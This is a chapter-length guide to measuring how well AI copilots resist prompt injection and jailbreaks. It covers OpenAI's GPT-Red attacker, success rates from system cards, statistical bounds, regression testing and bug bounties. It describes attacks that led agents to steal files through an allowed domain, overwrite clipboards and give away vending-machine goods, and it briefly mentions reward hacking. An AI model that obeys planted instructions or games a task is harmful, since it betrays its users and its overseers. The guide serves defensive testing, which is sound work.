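Human competitions are expensive to repeat for every new version. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an alternative, a language model trained to find attacks. OpenAI trained it through self-play, alongside several defending models that were learning at the same time. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of an email or a web page, and what counts as success. GPT-Red revises its attack after each response, as OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser does. It earns a reward when a defender fails, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

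*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest documented training run for language model safety. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI added a section on GPT-Red to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August. The section covers jailbreaks and injections, which OpenAI calls direct and indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, in about 0.05% of attempts, and indirect attacks in 3.77%. The indirect rate, about 75 times as high, is the relevant one for testing whether a copilot can safely read a stranger's email.

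Neither figure measures how the model would do against a different attacker, because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's own attacks. Among the smaller models, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Yet when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub on five models, Luna was the only one that carried any out. Testers would therefore rank Luna quite differently depending on which of these attackers they used.

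GPT-Red did very well against models that had not trained on its attacks. OpenAI copied the competition's scenarios and attacked GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. The human figure looks low, because the competition's collection contains 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. Participants must therefore have broken the model in at least 13 of the full 37 scenarios, or 35%. OpenAI may have used different people or a different measure of success, and GPT-Red's real advantage over humans may be smaller than it seems. Still, its 84% success rate shows that human attackers can miss a lot under the same permissive conditions.

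GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then used the attacks on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Copilot testers can likewise make thousands of attempts on a copy, then a few on the product itself.

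OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself so that criminals can't use it. Other companies need a different attacker, and using several makes it less likely that every attacker misses the same weakness. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection had Gray Swan test it with an automated attacker, the injection arena and a public contest with rewards, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

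### How a weak test produces a good result

The most common shortcut is to test the model without its harness. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application in which an outdated component let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a crafted file. Prompting the model could not have revealed this flaw. A test record that lists the model but not the app's version, tools or permissions is a sign of this shortcut.

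A model's name may not identify which version a copilot runs. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety results for the August version at its lowest reasoning setting. Those results don't cover a coding copilot that runs the July version at a higher reasoning setting.

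Perfect scores are a sign that a test's attacks are stale. OpenAI reports that on known injections through connectors, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. Once models score 1.000, the test can't be used to tell which is better. On stronger versions of the same attacks, aimed at search and function calls, Sol scored 0.910.

Which model the attacks first broke matters as much as their age. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The researchers published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had not worked on any closed model. A company that tried these on a copilot with a closed model would probably record no successes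 and learn almost nothing. It helps to run any collection on an older, vulnerable model first. If the attacks fail there too, either they are too weak or the test is broken. CAISI's staff, for example, had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before relying on them.

A lenient judge marks runs as safe even though the copilot did harm. One sign is a mismatch between the judge's verdicts and the action log, such as a run marked safe in which the copilot marked the notice as read. A program can check the mailbox, so the language model only has to judge the summary. Someone should also read a sample of the runs, including those the judge marked as safe.

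Judges can also report successes that didn't happen, and a larger attempt budget makes this more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts. If a single success counts as breaking a scenario, the chance that the judge wrongly reports the scenario as broken over 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its jailbreak test, where results vary more at high budgets because the grader has to be right about every attempt.

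Finally, a copilot can pass a security test while failing at its ordinary work. OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks did not reduce its normal capabilities, but the announcement gives no figures for this. Reflection reports that its model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation.

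In the mailbox test, the copilot might skip all mail from outside the company, or the mail tool might time out before it reaches the marketing email. In both cases the model never reads the notice, and a careless tester would record that the attack failed. The log shows whether the hostile email reached the model. If it didn't, the run belongs in a separate column. If a safeguard removed the email, the safeguard worked, as long as it doesn't also remove ordinary marketing emails. If the tool timed out, the tester has to repeat the run.

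## Reading attack success rates

Before releasing Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic attacked the model in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Both figures are correct attack success rates, and Anthropic published them side by side. The model would look almost immune or weak depending on which rate was quoted alone.

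### What the percentage counts

The share of attempts that succeed is the better guide when an attacker sends one hostile email to each of many employees. When an attacker keeps trying the same person, it is better to use the share of scenarios with at least one success.

A setting can look safer by one measure and less safe by the other. Anthropic also tested computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. With extended thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts and in 7 of 14 scenarios. Without it, they succeeded in fewer attempts (6.21%) but more scenarios (9 of 14). With only 14 scenarios, these differences mean little, but a vendor could quote whichever measure it preferred.

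The share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Anthropic's browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%). The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and attacks succeeded in 32.5% of scenarios. Per attempt, however, attacks succeeded more often in the browser test (3.70%) than in the coding test.

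Rates also depend on where the attacks came from. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic now reports for each new model, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It includes only attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on many of the models attacked. A result "within 15 attempts" means 15 attacks from this fixed collection, so later attempts are not adapted to the results of earlier ones.

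Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. Both tests are called "adaptive", but their set-ups differed. In computer use, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In coding, it optimised them against "a previous set of models", and Anthropic then tried the resulting attacks on the new ones. The attack success rate in coding fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, but part of that drop could come from attacks that fitted older models better. This is less of a concern for the drop in computer use, from 7.14% to 0.54%.

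Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. Both constraints are weaker for attackers who practise on their own copy of the product.

Finally, the reader has to know which safeguards were running. Anthropic's probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4. "With safeguards" can mean different things even for one model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, based on Anthropic's May system card. The July card reports 0.08% for the same model with auto mode. Both report 31.5% without safeguards, so the safeguards, not the model, probably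 changed between the two measurements.

A customer may also be running a configuration that appears in neither column. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, its office agent, once with no safeguards and once with auto mode, which adds a classifier to the probes. Cowork always uses the probes, so a customer with auto mode off has the probes without the classifier. For that customer, the attack success rate for Opus 5 could be anywhere between the published rates of 3.70% and 0%.

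### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a set of figures that can test this formula. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts

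1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The formula's prediction is slightly too high for ten attempts and far too high for a hundred. It treats every scenario as equally hard, and they evidently aren't. Once an easy scenario has broken, further attempts at it add nothing to the count. A scenario that no attack in the collection breaks adds nothing even after a hundred attempts.

A simple model with two kinds of scenario fits the figures much better. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The expected success rates are then 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred, which almost exactly match the published figures. However, no scenario in this model has a success rate of 4.7% per attempt. A company whose copilot was used in one of the vulnerable scenarios would face a rate of 7.5% per attempt.

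Three data points can't show that the scenarios fall into two such groups. The resistant scenarios might have a very small chance of breaking instead of none. The success rates would be nearly the same either way up to a hundred attempts but would differ at ten thousand, so it isn't safe to extrapolate beyond the largest budget tested.

The formula can also give a figure that is too low, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers won some scenarios only when they could see their earlier attempts. The formula is best used as a check. If the published rate for many attempts is well below the prediction, some scenarios are much weaker than the average suggests, and the reader should ask for the results for each scenario.

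Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The published rate is 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or 15 successes. Attacks succeeded in only 1 of the 14 scenarios, so all 15 successes came from its 200 attempts, a rate of 7.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries that scenario 15 times has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. With probes switched on, the overall rate was 0.25%, or 7 successes, still in only one scenario.

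Averages across different kinds of work hide even more. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5, running with extended thinking and no safeguards, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in the browser. The mean, about 10%, would greatly overestimate the rate for a coding copilot and greatly underestimate it for one that reads web pages.

### What zero successes prove

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. A result of zero still allows a true rate above zero, and it is possible to calculate how far above. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

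(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 129 trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true attack success rate is 2.3%. At that rate, one test in twenty of this size would still end with no successes. After 20 scenarios with no success, the bound is about 14%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success, and few companies' own tests come near that number.

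The trials have to be independent, so it is safer for *n* to count scenarios than attempts. The browser test made 10 attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. Attempts at the same scenario share a task and web page, so if nine fail, the tenth probably will too. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.23%, ten times lower than counting scenarios. With *n* = 129, the result supports the narrower claim that attackers with ten attempts would succeed in at most about 2.3% of scenarios like these.

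The phrase "like these" limits the claim, because Anthropic curated the scenarios and they are not a random sample of the pages people visit. It chose scenarios in which the model would always see the attack, so the test is harder than ordinary browsing in that respect.

The drop from one success to zero is also weak evidence of improvement, because a single lucky attack could account for it. With auto mode on, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 had succeeded in only 1 of the 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate is about 3.6% for one success in 129 trials and 2.3% for none. The runs without safeguards are better evidence that the model itself improved, since the success rate there fell from 31.5% of attempts to 3.70%.

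An upper bound on the success rate of one set of attacks doesn't carry over to a new kind of attack. In the outside test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. Zero successes in 72 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new, targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). His sample was too small to fix the rate precisely, but it was enough to show that the rate for his attack wasn't 4%. The original bound still holds for the kind of attacks the testers used.

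The same limit applies to very large numbers of attempts. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes inviting the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secret. With *n* = 6,000, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.05%.

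But the emails were far from independent trials. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval at first had the assistant process emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. He then changed the set-up to give each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the assistant recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. He had also told it not to reply, to save money, so attackers could learn little from a failed attempt.

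Irarrázaval concluded that he was less worried about injection than before. His result is some reason to worry less about plain emails sent to an assistant that rarely answers, but it is little evidence about other uses of the same model. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

### The figures published in 2026

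The table below gives the main success rates for prompt injection. The rates for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February system card. The last two rows come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which reports on a public ranking run by Gray Swan. All other rates come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and were measured with extended thinking on. The middle columns show results without added safeguards, except in the rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gray Swan ranking, where safeguards may have been active.

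| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | At least one success | With the developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 attempts | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 2.09% of attempts, 15 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
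| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts | 5.11% of attempts, 8 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts | 0.08% of attempts, 1 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |
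| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 2.3% within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | Not given | 94.3% within 15 attempts | Not given |

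The two rows for Opus 4.6 show that attack success depends heavily on the kind of work. The model resisted every attack in coding, but attacks succeeded in most computer-use scenarios. The computer-use percentages are probably less precise than they look. 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test did too, the safeguards only reduced the number of scenarios where an attack succeeded from 11 to 8.

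The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much clearer. The rate without safeguards fell in every test, and in the browser the drop from 81 to 11 broken scenarios is far too large to be chance. On Opus 4.8, however, extended thinking lowered the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A company that changes a model's thinking setting therefore can't assume that the published rate still applies, or predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

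Anthropic has since published cards for newer models, so the Opus 5 figures no longer describe its latest ones, though many products may keep using Opus 5. In its summary of tests on Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. The next card covers the models that thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Comparing one developer with another

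On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna within 15 attempts. Meta's Muse Spark had the best result outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. All the models faced the same attacks, which makes this a better comparison than most, though still not a controlled one.

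Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. If they did, the comparison favoured the rival models, and Anthropic's real lead could be larger. The choice of attacks, however, can put a rival at a disadvantage. The collection came from a competition in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets, so some of the attacks were fitted to it, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's result isn't directly comparable.

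A different attacker can also reverse the ranking of models. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Luna did worst on Gray Swan's benchmark but best against OpenAI's GPT-Red. The models had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so Gray Swan's benchmark is probably the better guide to how they respond to outside attackers.

Developers also report results differently. As VentureBeat points out, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers injection in one section, about known attacks through connectors, and gives a robustness score where higher is better. A perfect score means no attack worked, while 100% in one of Anthropic's tables would mean every attack did. Even after converting one scale to the other, a reader would be comparing OpenAI's results for known attacks through connectors with Anthropic's results for adaptive attacks on coding or browsing.

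Having an outside organisation run the same tests on everyone's models removes some of these problems. Gray Swan attempts this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, had a rate of 94.3%. The difference between the two Gemini models is too small to choose a product by, but Nemotron's rate is so much higher that flaws in the test method are very unlikely to explain the gap.

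Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also works with companies it ranks. Anthropic uses its attacker, and Nvidia helped develop 12 new benchmarks. Nvidia's poor result suggests that these relationships haven't led to much favourable treatment.

The tracker's figures aren't reliably comparable with those in Anthropic's card. Both tests come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but they might use different scenarios, attacks or settings. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% in the card seems to put it ahead of Argon, which has 2.3% in the tracker, but Anthropic's models rank behind Argon in the tracker's comparison.

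The tracker also includes a much lower rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but that rate measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, rather than injection. The test had 25 scenarios, and one scenario would be 4%, so 0.8% must be an average over repeated runs or some other finer measure. To compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Opus 5 on injection, a buyer would need a rate for each from the same injection test.

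Two tests of the same activity can also differ on how one developer's models compare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. A company that wants Haiku for a copilot that clicks through web forms should give more weight to the worse result until it has tested its own product.

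### What a rate can and cannot establish

A published or measured rate can establish three things:

- A regression. When a developer runs the same test on an old and a new version, a higher rate is a warning whatever the test's other faults. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although Opus 4.8 was the more capable model. The company's safeguards closed the gap in practice, so a customer who used the model without them had more reason to worry about the upgrade.
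- A ranking under the same test. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the browser (0.93% of attempts against 3.70%) and worse in computer use (2.25% against 0.54%). Each order holds for its own test, and a company should go by the test closest to its own copilot's work.
- The existence of a hole. One confirmed success is enough, however low the rate. The 15 successes against Opus 5 in computer use prove that the scenario concerned has a weakness, and an average of 0.54% is no reason to leave it alone.

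There are two things people often want from a rate that it can't give them:

- Safety against new attacks. Even a rate of zero over thousands of trials describes the attacks in the test. Anthropic makes this point about fixed collections, and stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.
- The chance of a breach in use. This also depends on how much hostile text the copilot reads, which the estimate of a year's exposure showed to be very uncertain, and on what the copilot has permission to do once an attack succeeds. A copilot with a 5% rate and no access to private data may be a smaller risk than one with a 0.5% rate that can send the whole mailbox to a stranger.

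## Testing again after deployment

A test shows how one version of a copilot, with certain data and tools, handles the attacks its testers knew or could invent. After release, attackers learn which methods work, the developer replaces the model, and customers add connectors, plugins and permissions.

### Why a result expires

A new product can fail even if its developer has tested the model inside it. VentureBeat reports that days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal a user's files. The attacker planted a document with hidden instructions in a folder the user had connected to Cowork. Claude then sent private files out through Anthropic's own web domain, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Testing Opus 4.5 alone could not have revealed this attack, because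 the sandbox and its list of permitted domains were part of the product.

Release also lets far more people experiment. Fortune (2025) reported in October that users of OpenAI's new Atlas browser were already sharing injections that worked on it. One of them hid a copying command in a web page's buttons, so that an agent that clicked one could overwrite a victim's clipboard with a malicious link. The harm would come only when the victim pasted the link, which might be long after a tester had stopped recording.

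Swapping the model can change the result even more. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran 11 models in the same harness against the same planted messages, with 949 attacked runs per model. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Reflection then added a short policy to the harness's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool output as data. Inkling's rate fell to 1.1%, and the rate for Reflection's own model, Beam, fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. A developer who deleted such a policy while shortening the system prompt could undo the improvement without noticing. All the attacks followed one fixed template, so the low rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

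The table lists changes that should trigger a retest.

| Change | What it can break | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new reasoning setting | Resistance to jailbreaks and injections, in either direction | Past attacks, fresh adaptive attacks, wrongful refusals and ordinary work |
| Edited system prompt | Instructions that were holding attacks back | Past attacks and wrongful refusals |
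| New connector, plugin or tool server | Adds an injection point, a route out, or both | The map, then attacks that combine the new tool with each existing one |
| Wider permissions or fewer approval prompts | A failed safeguard does more damage | Every forbidden action, requested by a script in place of the model |
| New version of the app or harness | Filters on links and images, protection of settings files | Each route out, and edits to each sensitive file |
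| Retrained classifier | Attacks it used to catch, or legitimate work it used to allow | Labelled examples of both |
| Two agents start sharing a folder | One agent's output becomes the other's trusted input | An injection planted in the first agent's task and aimed at the second |
| New department or new kind of task | Scenarios that the first test never included | New scenarios built from that department's work |
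| Published attack on a similar product | Attackers now know the method | A harmless version of the attack, with variations, on every copilot in use |
| Security patch | Other routes to the same harm remain open | The original attack, variations on it, and each link of the chain separately |
| No known change | The developer may have changed something unannounced | A small fixed set of attacks, on a schedule |

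The last row matters most to customers, who often don't control when the developer updates the model or its filters. The tester should record the date, model version, app version, system prompt, tools and permissions with every result, so that later results can be compared with it.

### Replaying old attacks and finding new ones

A regression test, which runs the same attacks on the old and new versions, should include some attacks that worked on other models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of the attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition also worked on different models.

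However, old attacks gradually stop revealing weaknesses. By May 2026, the attacks in Anthropic's existing browser test almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic then had professional red teamers find new attacks on more complex web pages, which produced a 31.5% attack success rate against the model without safeguards. A regression test that used only the old attacks would have missed this weakness. In coding tests, the automated attacker Shade similarly found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models until Gray Swan trained a stronger version.

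Testers therefore need to both replay old attacks and try new ones. Replaying old attacks takes little effort, so it can be done after every change, and it can show that a fixed vulnerability has returned. Trying new attacks takes more effort and makes most sense after the model or tools change, and every few months even if they don't. Testers then add each new attack that works to the set they replay.

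The regression from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was uneven, as the attack success rates per attempt with extended thinking show:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 4.2% | 0.5% |

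Anthropic wrote that its safeguards brought the system in line with Opus 4.7. That may be fair for the three tests together, but in computer use the rate with safeguards was still about eight times that of Opus 4.7. The improvement in the browser is also uncertain, because the red teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put that model at a disadvantage. For coding, Anthropic defended the regression as part of a better balance between resisting attacks and raising false alarms. Customers might agree with that choice, but they need to know about the regression to decide.

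Some apparent regressions are noise. In the computer-use test, the share of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 50.0% to 57.1% with the safeguards on. Anthropic attributes the increase to one of the 14 scenarios, which went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1.

### How many runs a regression test needs

Suppose attacks on the old version of a copilot succeed 1% of the time, and the tester wants to know if an update has raised the rate to 3%. By the usual conventions, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed (the 5% level), and should detect a real rise to 3% in 80% of cases (80% power). The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

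*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the difference that the tester wants to detect, so the number of runs needed grows quickly as that difference shrinks. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

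With 765 runs of each version, a typical result would be 8 successful attacks on the old version and 23 on the new one. With 100 runs of each, it would be 1 and 3, a difference that could easily happen by chance. To keep the runs reasonably independent, the tester should spread them over many scenarios and attacks.

Few companies can afford 1,530 runs for every update. Running 30 a week would take about six months to reach 765 for one version, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Smaller teams have cheaper options:

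- They can settle for detecting large changes. By the same formula, a rise from 1% to 10% takes roughly 100 runs of each version.
- They can concentrate on scenarios where attacks already work some of the time, if necessary with the safeguards off. A rise from 20% to 50% takes only about 36 runs of each version. The result then applies to those weak points and not to the product as a whole.
- They can repeat the scripted checks of the structural defences, where a single success proves that a safeguard has failed.
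- They can use other people's measurements of the model. Gray Swan (2026) publishes the results of its Frontier Hazard Tracker for anyone to examine and cite. These can warn a customer that a new model is weaker, though they don't cover the customer's own connectors and permissions.

A team that tests many injection points separately should also expect false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should therefore repeat a suspicious test with new runs before delaying the update. If the update has removed a safeguard, the team should act without waiting for statistical confirmation.

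### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

OpenAI runs its automated attacks on the Atlas browser's agent in a continuous cycle. When the automated attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains an updated agent, prioritizing the attacks that the current one fails to resist. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and the safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new method, it can imitate it and put it through the same cycle.

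By December 2025, one round of this process had led OpenAI to release a new version of the agent to all Atlas users. The attacker had found methods that did not appear in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports, including some that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

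OpenAI would not say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, so outsiders can't judge how much a round of the cycle helps. The agent might have learned mainly to recognise this attacker's style. OpenAI could check this by testing the agent against a different attacker.

Most companies that deploy a copilot can't retrain its model, but they can still search for attacks on their own configuration and respond with tighter permissions or filters. When the developer ships a retrained model, these companies have to test again, since training against one class of attack may change other behaviour.

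### Bug bounties and competitions

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI already had one for conventional security vulnerabilities, and in March 2026 it opened a second for misuse and safety risks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the new programme covers planted text that hijacks an agent, if the researcher can reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that researchers may attack only their own test accounts, and that each flaw must have a clear remedy.

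The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating accidents they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious attacks. If a hostile email works 10% of the time and 1,000 employees' copilots read it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes, yet the researcher who found it would not qualify for a reward. A lack of paid reports is therefore weak evidence that a copilot resists attacks with a low success rate, and no evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

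Anthropic uses a different kind of bounty to measure its models. For the Opus 4.8 system card, it had Gray Swan run a one-week contest in which expert red teamers won prizes for successful injections in 12 scenarios. The participants did not know which model they were attacking. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which stopped them from collecting prizes for slight variations of one attack. The contest included earlier Claude models and other companies' models, so Anthropic could compare them under the same conditions.

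Anthropic repeated the contest for Sonnet 5 with 11 new scenarios and again included Opus 4.8, which had already been released by then. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 0.19% of attempts on each of these two models, compared with 1.41% on Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% on GPT-5.5 and 6.66% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. As in the Gray Swan benchmark, only the other developers' models may have had safeguards on.

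Recurring contests are most useful alongside an automated attacker, because contest results alone can be misleading. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in the contest, but in Anthropic's automated coding test, attacks succeeded in 0.31% of attempts on Sonnet 5 and 7.03% on Opus 4.8. The test used different scenarios, and Shade had up to 200 attempts at each, so it may have found weaknesses that people did not look for or reach within a week.

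Gray Swan now runs such contests regularly. In spring 2025, it held a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). Its contests on indirect prompt injection began in late 2025 and continued with the one whose results appeared in March 2026. Reflection lists further rounds in April, June, July and August. Smaller challenges appear every Wednesday on Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*. Microsoft ran its own contest, LLMail-Inject, from December 2024 to February 2025, in which participants attacked specific defences against injection. Microsoft's security team says in MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) that it wanted to advance those defences and raise awareness of the attacks.

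In late 2026, Gray Swan began a three-week bounty for prompt injections against production harnesses, the software that customers use. It avoids a major weakness of contests that attack models without their product safeguards. Reflection, which entered Beam and helped pay for the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge yet, but has not reported any results. The bounty is probably the $300,000 challenge that Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* on 20 October.

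Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these events. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian-language article, reports that the company uses participants' attacks to train Shade and a filter called Cygnal, and sells both. Its cofounder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties don't invalidate the results, but they are a reason to want measurements from other organisations too.

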